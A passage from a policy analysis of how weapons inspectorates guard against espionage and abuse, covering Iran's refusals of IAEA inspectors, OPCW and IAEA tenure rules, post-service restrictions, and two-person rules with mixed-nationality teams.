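| Suspension of access | Closes sites to all inspectors | The IAEA holds that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement |

The IAEA model requires a state to issue visas "as quickly as possible", while the chemical weapons rules set a 30-day deadline and require visas valid for at least two years. If there is no deadline, a state can keep an inspector out by delaying a visa and blaming its consulate, without creating the record that a formal objection would leave.

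A state may also declare an official persona non grata, meaning no longer welcome, which is separate from the designation of inspectors. Iran did this to the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, according to cash.ch's *Iran kritisiert Internationale Atomenergiebehörde scharf*.

### Iran's withdrawal of consent in 2023

On 16 September 2023 Iran told the IAEA it was withdrawing the designation of several experienced inspectors. Grossi condemned the step the same day as "disproportionate and unprecedented" in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran* (2023). He acknowledged that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it, but said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for the country.

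The IAEA did not publish the number of inspectors barred, but VOA's *Iran's Barring of Inspectors Is Serious Blow to IAEA's Work, Grossi Says* (2023), a Reuters report, quoted a diplomat who put it at eight, all French or German. If that is right, the core group had about 24 members. More than 100 inspectors remained designated for Iran, but the same diplomat said the Iran team had only one expert left in uranium enrichment, the process that can produce material for a bomb. Another diplomat thought the IAEA probably had fewer than five other people with the necessary knowledge.

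Iranian officials justified the decision by citing the conduct of foreign governments. Press TV's *US, E3 misused IAEA to achieve own political objectives* (2023) reported the foreign ministry's charge that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had abused the agency for political ends. In October Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, said the inspectors came from three European countries that had shown "harsh political behaviors". Davenport (2023), in *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, also quotes him as saying the inspectors themselves had "politically oriented agendas". Iran did not support this objection with examples of what the inspectors had done, which would have made it more relevant.

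The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) records the agency's reply. Grossi called it "extreme and unjustified" to link member states' statements to inspectors of the same nationality, because this made technical work depend on politics. On 31 October he asked Eslami to reconsider. Eslami answered on 15 November that Iran was within its rights and that the warning about impeded inspections had no legal basis, but that he was "exploring possibilities" to meet the request. The Board took no action when it met that month. The dispute was still unresolved at the IAEA's General Conference a year later, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi*.

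Grossi's argument is sound, but "unprecedented" is questionable. In January 2007, a month after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, an Iranian lawmaker announced that the country would bar 38 inspectors. *iran response to iaea board report* (2025), an unsigned blog post, asserts that Iran has never had to accept American inspectors and could lawfully refuse British, French and German ones too, though it calls Iran's political reason regrettable. The post's reading fits the model, which sets no limit on the grounds for refusal.

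The 2023 decision damaged the IAEA's work without stopping it. Inspectors continued to visit Iran's enrichment plants until June 2025, and the agency could still estimate how much uranium Iran had enriched. The greater loss was probably in the agency's ability to notice undeclared activity. In January 2023 an inspector had spotted a subtle, unreported change to a group of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The change had caused enrichment to spike to 83.7%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. Diplomats told Reuters that this inspector was a Russian and that Iran withdrew his designation later that year, shortly before the others. None of them is reported to have said that Iran removed him because of his discovery, but his case shows that a state can lawfully exclude an inspector who has just found something it failed to declare.

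### Refusals over an inspector's conduct

Iran has also objected to particular inspectors because of their work. In 2010 it refused two who had recently worked in the country, saying that their reporting on its nuclear programme was incorrect. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *IAEA chief calls on Iran to reconsider rejection of inspectors* (2010) records that Yukiya Amano, Grossi's predecessor, expressed full confidence in their professionalism and impartiality. A state can dispute a finding with evidence. If it instead removes the inspector who made it, other inspectors may become more cautious about what they write.

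Iran had a better argument for refusing inspectors in 2025. After an inspection of the Fordow enrichment plant on 14 May, two inspectors took some pages of a design questionnaire to Vienna. The pages, which partly described the plant's interior, should have stayed at the site. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency returned them on 26 May, admitted the oversight and expressed regret. In June, Israel and the United States attacked several Iranian nuclear sites, including Fordow. Iran objected to both inspectors in August, claiming they had breached the safeguards agreement.

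The agency called the decision unjustified, saying that the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and that nobody had breached confidentiality. It may be right, but outsiders cannot check what was on the pages, and a government whose plant has just been bombed has an understandable reason to be strict about documents describing it. Withdrawing consent for two named people over an error their employer has admitted is close to the intended use of designation.

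### Iran's accusations and access in 2026

Iran's more recent accusations concern the agency as a whole. In September 2026, its mission in Vienna accused the IAEA of exposing "highly confidential information" about the nature and location of its nuclear stockpiles while Iran's enemies were looking for targets. Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects IAEA Calls to Resume Nuclear Inspections* reported the accusation; the outlet is partisan, but the wording is the mission's own. The complaint has some basis in the model agreement, which allows the IAEA to publish summarized information about a state's nuclear material only if that state agrees. The IAEA can reply that the Security Council had asked it to report on Iran. The mission was complaining about what the agency published, which refusing individual inspectors would not change.

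On 15 November, Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, came closer to an accusation of spying. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports him as saying that the IAEA probably asked to visit damaged sites to assess how well American weapons had worked. He offered no evidence of this motive. But even an honest inspector's description of the damage could help the air forces that caused it, so the worry does not depend on who the inspectors are.

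Inspection agencies can also be suspicious of the states they inspect. *Iran's disclosure of confidential IAEA documents*, an encyclopedia article, describes a mid-2025 dispute over the IAEA's concern that Iran had been collecting and analysing the agency's confidential documents. An inspected state's intelligence service may be studying the inspectors for reasons other than defence.

For now, the choice of inspectors has little practical effect in Iran. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), 122 inspectors were designated for the country in September 2025, but since the attacks in June they had been able to enter only the Bushehr power plant. Inspections later resumed at most undamaged sites in Tehran, until Iran declared the agreement that provided for them void. Another war began on 28 February 2026. In September 2026, inspectors visited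 Bushehr but no other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

In November Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Gharibabadi said that the bombed sites would stay closed until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions were met. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA still does not know what has happened to about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which it thinks could be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further.

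### The argument for a right of refusal

An inspected state may know things about a candidate that the inspectorate cannot find out. Its counter-intelligence service might recognize a proposed chemist as someone who once worked under diplomatic cover in a neighbouring country. A right to refuse without giving reasons lets the state act on such knowledge without exposing an informant. It also guards against a spy placed by the sending state, whom that state's own security clearance would not screen out.

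Refusal usually does limited harm to an honest inspector, who keeps the job and can work in other countries. An inspectorate that rejects a candidate on the same suspicion during recruitment may end a career. It is therefore reasonable to require less proof from a state barring an inspector from its plants than from an employer dismissing one.

States may need the right to refuse an inspector before they agree to inspections at all. A draft AI treaty requires inspectors acceptable to both sides for similar reasons. Without this right, a suspicious government might follow an unwanted inspector everywhere, delay the inspector's visa, or show the whole team as little as possible.

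The right to refuse an inspector gives the inspected state only incomplete protection. Its files may contain nothing about an intelligence officer with a genuine scientific career, and a small state may have hardly any files to search. A counter-intelligence service that does recognize a spy may prefer to admit and watch them, since the sending state could replace a refused spy with one the service does not know.

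### The argument against it

A state that is hiding a violation will want to exclude the inspectors most likely to find it. Because a state need not give a reason for refusing an inspector, nobody can tell whether it is hiding a violation or has a genuine security concern. The state can also narrow the pool gradually, by accepting a long list of inspectors and later objecting to those who ask the best questions.

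The right to refuse an inspector gives the inspected state some influence over inspectors' careers. A specialist who has spent years learning about one country's plants may hesitate to write a blunt report if it could end that work. The inspectorate can reduce this pressure by publicly defending refused inspectors, as Yukiya Amano did when he headed the IAEA, and by giving them equally good posts, but it cannot easily replace their familiarity with the sites.

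Refusing a whole nationality does even more damage when expertise is concentrated in a few countries. A senior diplomat told Reuters that few countries have enrichment experts and those countries are very reluctant to release them. By refusing French and German inspectors, Iran could therefore deprive the IAEA of much of its enrichment expertise while still accepting most of the inspectors on the list. Such refusals also treat inspectors as representatives of their governments, although inspectors have a duty to act independently of them.

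An inspected state could argue that seconded inspectors have ties to their governments that it cannot investigate from outside. This is a fair reason to look harder at a candidate from a hostile state, but it does not justify removing inspectors whom the state has watched at work for years without finding fault, simply because their governments have criticized it.

How freely a state should be able to refuse inspectors depends largely on how easily the inspectorate can replace them. The state should be free to refuse several without explanation if fifty inspectors can count chemical drums equally well. But when only six can recognize a hidden change in an enrichment plant, each refusal affects what the inspectorate can find.

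### Ways to limit abuse

A simple cap on total refusals would not have stopped Iran from removing most of the enrichment experts in 2023. Iran did so with eight refusals, and a cap of ten per cent on a list of 122 would have allowed 12. A cap would have to apply within each specialty. It could also force a state that had used up its refusals to admit someone it knew to be a spy, and an inspectorate could exploit it by first proposing people the state was certain to reject. American jury selection is a better model. Lawyers may strike a few jurors without explanation and others only for good cause. A treaty could similarly allow one or two unexplained refusals in each specialty and require reasons after that.

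Under the chemical weapons rules, inspectors are agreed from a list in advance, so a state cannot wait to see who is coming and then object. But the inspectors Iran removed in 2023 had been on its list for years, and it removed them without waiting for a particular visit. A stronger rule would let an inspector continue until the state had accepted a replacement with the same expertise, unless there was credible evidence of spying. An advance list also gives the state's intelligence service more time to study the people on it, including those it might try to recruit.

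New agreements should treat an inspector as accepted if the state does not object by a deadline. This is the easiest way to prevent a state from blocking inspectors by never answering, but it does not stop a state from openly refusing them, as Iran did. A state with a weak intelligence service might miss a reason to object before the deadline, but it could still object later. Visas need a similar deadline, because otherwise the state could cause the same delay by not issuing them.

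A neutral panel would deal more directly with bad reasons for refusing an inspector. The IAEA model already provides for arbitration of some disputes by a three-member tribunal, whose decision binds both sides. But each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator, and those two arbitrators have another 30 to agree on a third, which is too slow when an inspectorate needs a specialist within a week. The tribunal would also have to apply an agreement that allows states to object without giving reasons. A new treaty would need a standing panel and a list of acceptable reasons for refusal.

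Such a panel could have decided Iran's known cases without much secret evidence. It could have rejected the 2023 refusals based on the reason Eslami gave in public. In the Fordow case, both sides agreed that the inspectors had taken the pages, so the panel would only have needed to read them and decide how serious the mistake was. It would struggle more with a state that claimed to have secret proof of espionage. The panel could hear that evidence in private and, if the state refused to show it, count the objection as one of the few unexplained refusals the state is allowed. Governments would soon learn to offer better excuses, and some might invent accusations against honest inspectors, so the panel should keep the reasons confidential.

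No panel can force a government to give inspectors access, but a treaty could set a minimum number of accepted specialists for each important task and require the inspectorate to announce when it has too few to do the work properly. The IAEA model already lets the Board report a state to the Security Council when the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. A fixed minimum would make it harder for the Board to treat the loss of key experts as a staffing matter, as it could in 2023, but governments would still decide how to respond. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, and two months later the bombed sites were still closed.

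## Rotation, tenure limits and restrictions on returning home

An inspected state can refuse an inspector, but refusal does not protect what the inspector has already learned from visiting its plants. Other safeguards therefore put time limits on inspectors' postings and later employment. Rotation moves inspectors between sites, countries or posts at set intervals. A tenure limit sets the maximum number of years they may serve, and a cooling-off period temporarily bars former inspectors from certain jobs.

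People often confuse these measures, partly because of how the IAEA uses the word "rotation". The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2012) explained that at the IAEA it means leaving the agency after five or seven years, while other UN organizations use it for moves between posts. An inspector could therefore comply with the IAEA's policy and still visit the same plant for their entire time at the agency.

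### Closeness, recruitment and leaks

Rotation between sites is meant to keep inspectors from growing too close to the people they inspect. Someone who visits a plant every month gets to know its managers and may start accepting explanations that a newcomer would question. But rotation doesn't weaken an inspector's ties to the sending state, and it increases the information each inspector could take home. An inspector who moves to a different plant every year for seven years learns seven layouts instead of one. Rotation also leaves inspectors less familiar with each site, and familiarity helps them find violations. A newcomer would have been less likely to spot the subtle change to Iran's centrifuges in January 2023. Replacing half a team at a time would keep some of that familiarity.

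A tenure limit reduces what an intelligence service can gain by recruiting an inspector, because the service usually has to find, befriend and test a person before relying on them. If this takes two years, an inspector who serves three years can pass on secrets for at most one year, compared with eight for an inspector who serves ten. The limit does little against an officer placed by the sending state, because that officer can start spying on the first day and the state can later propose a successor.

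Cooling-off periods and bans on debriefing are meant to keep inspectors from carrying secrets home. A tenure limit makes these restrictions more necessary because inspectors return home sooner.

### Turnover in an inspectorate of 100

If an inspectorate keeps 100 posts filled, the number of people who leave each year is 100 divided by their average length of service in years. The last two columns of the table estimate how much useful knowledge they take with them, measured in years of experience and assuming inspectors learn at a steady rate.

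| Average service | Leavers a year | Leavers over ten years | Useful experience lost each year if secrets last three years | Useful experience lost each year if secrets last ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33 | 333 | 100 years | 100 years |
| 7 years | 14 | 143 | 43 years | 100 years |
| 10 years | 10 | 100 | 30 years | 100 years |

When secrets stay useful for ten years, length of service makes no difference to the total amount of useful secret knowledge that inspectors carry, because 33 people with three years' knowledge have about as much as ten people with ten years'. When secrets age quickly, long careers reduce that total, because much of what a ten-year inspector learned is out of date. Long careers therefore protect inspection plans, which may matter for only a few weeks, much better than they protect the layout of a plant that will stand for decades.

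Long service may also weaken the tie to the sending state. After ten years, an inspector's old superiors have probably moved on, and the inspector's family may have settled in the host city. The UN Joint Inspection Unit listed a weaker feeling of belonging or loyalty as a possible drawback of limited service. But the survey of officials lent to the European Commission suggests that plans for the next job are only one of several influences, so longer contracts would not guarantee loyalty.

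Long careers concentrate knowledge in a few people, so one resignation can remove a decade of experience and one disloyal inspector can do more damage. They also create fewer vacancies. In a treaty with 190 members, 33 vacancies a year would allow each state to fill a post about once every six years, but ten a year would allow it only once every 19 years. Governments with few nationals on the staff therefore have a reason to prefer short service, whatever its effect on secrecy.

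### The OPCW's seven-year limit

In 1999 the OPCW's member states made it a "non-career organisation", in which staff normally serve no more than seven years. The OPCW (2003) then set an average turnover of one-seventh a year for the staff covered by the limit. The policy seems to have more to do with sharing out posts than with countering espionage. The main decisions on it refer to competence, integrity and recruiting from as many countries as possible, and do not mention espionage. According to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023), the limit applies to nearly all professional staff, but not to language staff or General Service staff. These exemptions also suggest that the policy was not aimed at intelligence services, because translators and clerks may handle confidential papers.

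Member states have allowed exceptions almost from the beginning. The 2003 decision let the Director-General keep some staff beyond seven years, but only until the end of 2009. The OPCW's *Future Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2006) moved the deadline to April 2012 and called this "a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future". The OPCW (2011) used the same words when it moved the deadline again, to April 2016. This extension covered only work on verifying the destruction of chemical weapons and limited total service to ten years. In 2014 the OPCW capped rehired inspectors at 20% of all inspectors at any time. In 2017 its Executive Council called rehiring "a critical requirement to ensure continuity".

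In 2023, 35 inspectors reached the end of their regular tenure, including 21 team leaders, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). The 35 were roughly a third of its 100 or so inspectors, whereas even turnover under the seven-year limit would have meant about 14 departures. The peak may be partly because the OPCW ended earlier exceptions to the limit by a single deadline. The last people on extended contracts had to leave by April 2016, and anyone hired that year to replace them would have completed seven years in 2023.

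The Covid-19 pandemic made these inspectors harder to replace. The OPCW (2022) noted that there had been few inspections since 2020, so fewer new inspectors had gained enough experience for promotion than it would need.

Member states responded by loosening the policy. The OPCW (2023) conceded that the limit might keep the secretariat from working as well as it could. It allowed one-year extensions, up to three years beyond the usual seven, for no more than ten posts. The 2024 decision renewed permission to rehire inspectors after a break in service, for up to three years, if no other qualified candidate was available. It kept the 20% ceiling and scheduled a review for 2026. The OPCW (2025) went further and let former staff return once for a second seven-year tenure, normally after three years away, in at most 20 posts. A person could therefore serve 14 years, although the OPCW still describes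 itself as a non-career organization.

Some governments blocked general rehiring in 2023 because they feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions. Their concern was reasonable, since a post filled by a returning expert cannot go to someone from a country that has never had an inspector.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the OPCW's seven-year limit already causes a brain drain, and advise a future AI inspectorate to learn from it. The departures in 2023 and the repeated exceptions are good evidence that the OPCW lost experience it wanted to keep. They are weaker evidence that its inspections suffered, because the number of people who left does not indicate whether their successors missed anything. The pandemic also caused part of the shortage of experienced replacements.

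The OPCW tries to limit the loss of knowledge through better handovers. *Knowledge Transfer Processes* (Galindo, Constant and colleagues) describes three processes that the OPCW's knowledge management team runs to retain core knowledge, particularly when professional staff leave. These help successors but can conflict with secrecy, because a spy who obtains a thorough handover file gets information that was previously spread across several people's memories.

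The 2025 rule on rehiring does not restrict where former staff may work during their three years away, so an inspector could spend them in a defence ministry and then return to the OPCW. The hope of returning might encourage some former inspectors to keep the OPCW's secrets, but the organisation should still vet anyone it rehires as if they were new.

### The IAEA's long-term core

The IAEA requires some of its professional staff to leave and lets others stay until retirement. According to the IAEA, the first contract usually lasts three years, and the normal maximum is seven. The Director General can then grant renewable five-year appointments to excellent performers whose work needs continuity. Successive Directors General informally limited these long-term appointments to about 40% of professional staff. But the UN Joint Inspection Unit found that in November 2011 the share was 54% in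 the safeguards department, which employs the inspectors, compared with 18% across the departments for nuclear energy, science, safety and technical cooperation. As early as 1990, Mullen wrote in *Verification of a Chemical Weapons Convention* that the agency commonly renewed inspectors' five-year appointments and that few inspectors left.

Fewer than 34 professional staff, or under 3.6%, left because of the rotation policy in 2011. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) counted 1,136 regular professional staff, after 249 had left in two years, or about 11% a year. The IAEA expects 360 of the current staff to leave within seven years, 277 because they will reach retirement age and 83 because they are on their final fixed-term contracts. Given the recent rate of departures, the forecast must omit many resignations and other exits, but it still suggests that more staff will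 leave because of retirement than because of the tenure rule. Retired inspectors take their knowledge with them, but their home ministries can no longer offer them much of a career.

The agency has calculated that employing two people for seven years each costs €76,000 less than employing one person for 14 years, because turnover adds €74,000 in costs but saves €150,000. This saving is small compared with the possible harm from missing a violation that an experienced inspector would have noticed.

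A core of long-term staff can protect independence only if its members are selected fairly. The UN Joint Inspection Unit heard of two equally competent employees, one of whom received a long-term appointment while the other had to leave and was given no convincing explanation. It recommended consistent criteria and documented decisions. Mullen reported that political factors influenced promotions at the agency. If governments can also influence who stays, inspectors who want long careers will still have a reason to please them.

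The IAEA openly counts the return of trained nationals as a benefit of rotation for its member states. It is reasonable for them to bring home general skills, such as how to measure uranium accurately, but dangerous for them to bring home facts about a particular plant. To keep the benefit without the danger, an inspectorate has to tell its staff which knowledge they may use after they leave and which remains secret.

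### Enforcing restrictions after inspectors return

Once inspectors return home, they live under the sending state's law, and the inspectorate has no police or courts there. The sending state could enforce almost any restriction, but it is also the most likely to gain from a breach.

If inspectors may take pay only from the organization, the inspectorate can enforce this during their service by requiring them to declare their income and dismissing those who hide payments. After they return home, only the sending state can enforce it. Mullen records that Japan supplemented the incomes of its government employees at the IAEA, and that the United States gave its own employees "equalization allowances" when they returned to government service. He describes such payments as a way to attract applicants, but a government could also use a payment after return to reward an inspector for secrets. A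 ban on outside pay during service would not cover that payment. An inspectorate could ask sending states to publish these allowances and fix the amounts before the inspector leaves home.

A rule could bar inspectors from returning to an intelligence or weapons agency for a set time. The sending state would have to write this ban into its employment rules. If the treaty also contained the ban, other members could complain about a breach. They might notice a former inspector's name on a weapons laboratory's website, but they would rarely learn of a secret job in an intelligence service. A short ban would also fail to prevent some of the career moves that worry inspected states. David Kay, for example, joined the CIA twelve years after his inspection in Baghdad.

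The ban conflicts with a seconded inspector's right of return. The sending state would have to offer an equivalent post elsewhere, or someone would have to pay the inspector until the ban ended. If an inspectorate of 100 paid full salaries during a two-year ban, it would be supporting about 67 former inspectors at any time if inspectors served three years on average, and 20 if they served ten.

**A ban on debriefing** would forbid the home agency to question a returning inspector about secrets and forbid the inspector to answer. The inspectorate could hold the inspector to a signed undertaking, but only the sending state could punish the officials who asked, and its law might even require the inspector to answer them. A treaty could oblige its members to change such laws and make the questioning an offence. The inspectorate could refuse further candidates from a state caught in a breach,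 but most breaches would stay hidden because the questioning would happen inside a government office. The ban would still help honest former inspectors by giving them a legal reason to refuse.

An inspectorate can make an inspector's pension conditional on secrecy, and it needs the sending state's help to enforce this only if the inspector has stayed in a home pension scheme. The OPCW has a Provident Fund, a type of savings scheme that usually pays out when a person leaves (OPCW, 2025). In October 2024, its Executive Council had joining the UN's pension fund on its agenda (OPCW, 2024). A monthly pension would give the organization leverage over former inspectors for longer, but the UN fund generally requires five years of contributions before it grants one, so an inspector who served three years would not qualify.

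A deferred bonus would suit short service better. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year. An inspectorate that set aside a tenth of a $100,000 salary for seven years could pay out $70,000 in instalments over the five years that OPCW secrecy agreements last after employment. This might deter careless talk, but a government that badly wanted the secrets could easily replace the money. The inspectorate should have to prove a leak to an independent tribunal before it withholds anything. Otherwise it could use the bonus to punish former staff who criticize it.

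The inspectorate could keep checking inspectors after they leave by making the bonus conditional on a yearly declaration of their employer, and comparing the declaration with public sources. Only the sending state could search bank or travel records, and it would not want to report the result if its own intelligence service had received the secrets. Five years of checks would cover about 167 people if inspectors served three years on average, and 50 if they served ten. Both these checks and paid cooling-off periods are therefore more practical when inspectors serve longer.

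### The shrinking pool of experts

Strict bans on returning to government work may drive away the people an inspectorate most needs. A weapons physicist who cannot return to a government laboratory for several years may lose both a job and a career. The UN Joint Inspection Unit noted that even ordinary limits on service may discourage qualified applicants and leave some former staff struggling to find work. Sending states would also have less reason to lend their experts if they could not use them afterwards.

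Restrictions could apply to a former inspector's work instead of the employer. Former inspectors could return to a weapons laboratory but stay away from any project concerning the states they had inspected. This would preserve more careers but be harder to enforce, because nobody outside the laboratory could check what they told colleagues. It would work best for secrets of little use to people on other projects.

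An inspectorate could also recruit experts close to retirement, since they have little career left to lose. The OPCW's current rules limit this option because it cannot rehire former inspectors who would pass its retirement age during their new contract. Raising the age limit for specialist posts would cost less than paying younger experts to wait, although some older inspectors may be less willing or able to travel.

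Training young scientists would enlarge the pool and produce inspectors with no weapons agency to return to. The OPCW runs an Associate Programme that can prepare potential applicants, including people from countries with little chemical industry. The IAEA required safeguards inspectors recruited through a 2025 vacancy notice to complete six months of training. That is a sixth of a three-year contract, so the training is more worthwhile if inspectors stay longer. Training can teach someone to measure nuclear material or audit a chemical plant, but it is a poor substitute for experience building weapons.

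For the few posts that require such experience, a strict ban may prevent the inspectorate from getting a good inspector. The inspectorate should usually waive the ban and restrict what the inspector can see, because it can control access during an inspection but very little after the inspector goes home. Strict bans make more sense for posts that expose inspectors to long-lived secrets and that many candidates could fill.

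## Two-person rules and mixed-nationality teams

An inspectorate can start to control what its inspectors do on a visit by never letting any of them work alone. A two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with sensitive material or to carry out a sensitive action alone. According to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, the US Air Force uses it to prevent a lone person from mishandling or tampering with a nuclear weapon. In American missile silos, the crew must turn two keys at nearly the same time, in locks too far apart for one person to reach both.

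### What both people must be able to do

A second person achieves little just by being present. IAEA guidance on insider threats at nuclear plants requires both people to be authorized and to have an unobstructed view of each other and of the material. Each must also have enough training to recognize an unauthorized act or a wrong procedure, and be able to report it in time for others to stop it.

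The agency wrote these conditions for plants guarding their own material, but they apply equally well to inspectors. Suppose two inspectors are searching a cabinet of records, and only one of them reads the language. That inspector could put an incriminating page back and say it was a canteen bill, and the other would see nothing wrong. Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, describes how much language mattered when inspectors raided two Iraqi office buildings in September 1991 and had to choose quickly among thousands of pages. A searcher picked out the two most important reports on the weapons programme, which were in Arabic.

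A second inspector without the relevant technical training is a weak check on the first. In former inspectors' recollections published by PNNL, a group visited the Iraqi site of Tarmiya in 1991 and reported a chemical plant unrelated to nuclear work. An expert from Oak Ridge, where the United States enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then identified two plants in their photographs, one for enriching uranium to about 5% and the other for enriching it further. Iraq later confirmed this.

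Each inspector also needs an independent way to report. If both inspectors must report through a team leader from the same ministry as one of them, the other may reasonably expect a complaint to have no effect. An inspectorate could let every inspector report directly to its head and to a separate security office.

Partners who have worked together for years may stop watching each other. The IAEA therefore advises managers to rotate the members of each pair whenever possible. Pairing inspectors at random also prevents a sending state from arranging for two of its own people to work together. The inspectorate should draw the pairs shortly before a visit, from people with the right skills.

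### Copying, planting, altering and remembering

An inspector can stop a partner from breaking the rules only if the violation is visible. Copying a document can be seen because it takes a camera, a copier or a long time with a pen. Exit searches and a ban on telephones can stop some of what a partner misses. But both partners have to know what they may not take. In 2025, two IAEA inspectors carried pages about Iran's Fordow plant to Vienna, and evidently neither stopped the other.

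A watchful partner can stop an inspector from planting a listening device unobserved. The two-person rule fails if the inspectorate itself approves the device, because the partner can only report it to people who already know. Kelley writes that UNSCOM's headquarters in New York let certain missile inspectors use their visits to plant sensors unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate, which in his view damaged its reputation beyond repair.

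Two signatures on every measurement make it harder for one inspector to alter a record, but technical methods can expose tampering even if the whole team colludes. In early 2003 a French-led team made two exact copies of each computer drive at Iraqi trading companies and gave one to the Iraqi authorities under an IAEA seal. It also calculated a digital fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit. Kelley explains that Iraq could then check for tampering by comparing the copies.

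A two-person rule cannot stop inspectors from remembering what they see. Counting the machines in a hall or noticing an unusual joint in a component is part of the job, so a partner cannot tell a disloyal inspector from an honest one. A disloyal inspector can write down the details at home that evening. The loss is limited because few people could reproduce a thousand pages of drawings from memory, but a single good idea may be the most valuable thing in those drawings.

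The only reliable defence is to show each inspector less. IAEA guidance recommends that plants divide sensitive information into separately controlled pieces, so that no insider can collect everything needed for a theft or an attack. Brazil went further and put up panels at its Resende enrichment plant to hide the centrifuges from inspectors.

The inspected state's own escort is a useful third person. Escorts already know the plant's secrets, so their presence reveals nothing new, and they have good reason to watch for hidden cameras. They are less suitable for protecting the findings, because their government may want a record to disappear, but paired inspectors can each guard against tampering by the other.

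### An illustrative calculation

Suppose each inspector has a 5% chance of being compromised, meaning that they secretly serve a government. The figure is invented, because nobody knows the true rate. If the two inspectors' loyalties are independent, the chance that both members of a pair are compromised is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. An act that needs both to collude is therefore twenty times less likely than one a compromised inspector could carry out alone.

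A single disloyal inspector can remember a secret and pass it on. If each inspector independently has a 95% chance of being loyal, the chance that both members of a pair are loyal is 90.25%. If every disloyal inspector reports what he or she sees, the chance of a leak is 9.75% for a pair and about 18.5% for a team of four. Adding inspectors therefore increases the risk of a leak, even though it also provides more people to watch the others.

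These figures change if both inspectors answer to the same government, because a government that has recruited one of its nationals may well have recruited the other.

| If one inspector is compromised, the chance that the other is too | Chance that both are compromised | Chance that at least one is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (no connection) | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 8.75% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
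| 100% (always together) | 5% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the second inspector provides no check, so the pair is as risky as one person working alone. The last two columns always add up to 10%, so each percentage point cut from the risk of collusion is added to the risk of a leak. Whether an inspectorate should pair people from unconnected states depends on whether a forged record or planted device would do more harm than a secret leaked from memory.

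The true chance of collusion in a mixed pair is probably well below the calculated 0.25%, because two compromised inspectors who serve rival governments may not know about each other and may want opposite things.

Teams of more than two add little protection against collusion. A second, unconnected inspector cuts the risk from 5% to 0.25%. Two more could remove at most the remaining 0.25 percentage points but would nearly double the risk of a leak. When inspectors must see a secret that will matter for decades, the inspectorate should normally send two people into the room and keep the rest of the team outside.

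Random pairing also limits the harm that two compromised inspectors can do together. If 5 of 100 inspectors are compromised, only 10 of the 4,950 possible pairs consist of two compromised people. An inspectorate with fixed pairs that happened to form one of those 10 would send it out repeatedly, whereas drawing a new pair at random for each visit would rarely put the same two people together.

### Two governments instead of one

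If the members of a pair come from different states, forging a finding requires either the help of both governments or two people willing to act without them. Mixed teams also make findings look fairer. After the 1991 Gulf War, Washington offered to inspect Iraq with its Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which had several hundred people on call and its own aircraft. According to Kelley, the team did not go because it was too big, too eager and would have cost a great deal, and because a large all-American team would not have been credible after the United States had led the war against Iraq. Yet Americans led the document raids in September 1991 and made up about 90% of the inspectors who took part.

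The main drawback of mixing nationalities is that more governments may learn the secret. Two compromised inspectors who serve the same government give it little more than one would, but if they serve different governments, both governments gain. The inspected state may care a great deal which governments these are. It might tolerate a leak to a distant country but not to a neighbour with a claim on its territory.

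Mixed teams can also disagree along national lines. An inspector whose government is friendly with the inspected state may refuse to sign an unwelcome finding, perhaps out of sincere disagreement. If the rules require unanimity, that inspector has a veto. Letting any member attach a written dissent is better, because governments can then judge whether the objection is technical or political.

Interpreters need the same attention as inspectors, because they may be the only people in the room who understand both sides. When Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan in 1995, UNSCOM brought a contract interpreter to question him. Kelley recalls that Kamel at once demanded that the man leave and said, "He works for me!" Kamel may have been lying, but nobody else present had a quick way to find out. A second interpreter, hired separately and from another country, could at least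 have checked the first one's translation.

### Allies that count as one

The governments of the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia have shared intelligence for decades. When an inspectorate judges the risk of collusion, it should therefore treat a team drawn from these four countries as if all its members came from one state.

The preparations for inspecting Iraq show how inspectors from allied countries can come under a common influence. The United States set up an office in Bahrain called Gateway, staffed by intelligence professionals from several Western countries in the war coalition. The office briefed inspectors for several days before they entered Iraq and debriefed them on their way home. According to Kelley, all of them learned enough to know where they fitted in, but some American and British inspectors received detailed instructions on what to look for and where. Inspectors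 from different countries therefore started with the same information from the same services, so their agreement was weaker confirmation than it looked, though this is not evidence that they falsified anything.

An inspectorate should count allies separately when assessing who might learn a secret, because even close allies keep secrets from each other. In 1946 the US Congress cut Britain off from American nuclear weapon secrets, although British scientists had helped to build the bomb, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958. The cautious approach is to assume both that allies will collude and that secrets could leak to each of them separately.

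No list of allied groups will be complete, because alliances change and some intelligence agreements are secret. The inspected state will also have its own view of which countries are allied. In 2023 Iran treated French and German inspectors as a bloc when it refused them. A treaty could name the groups from the start and let its members review them every few years. That negotiation would be unpleasant, but less heated than an argument about a particular team just before an inspection.

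### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

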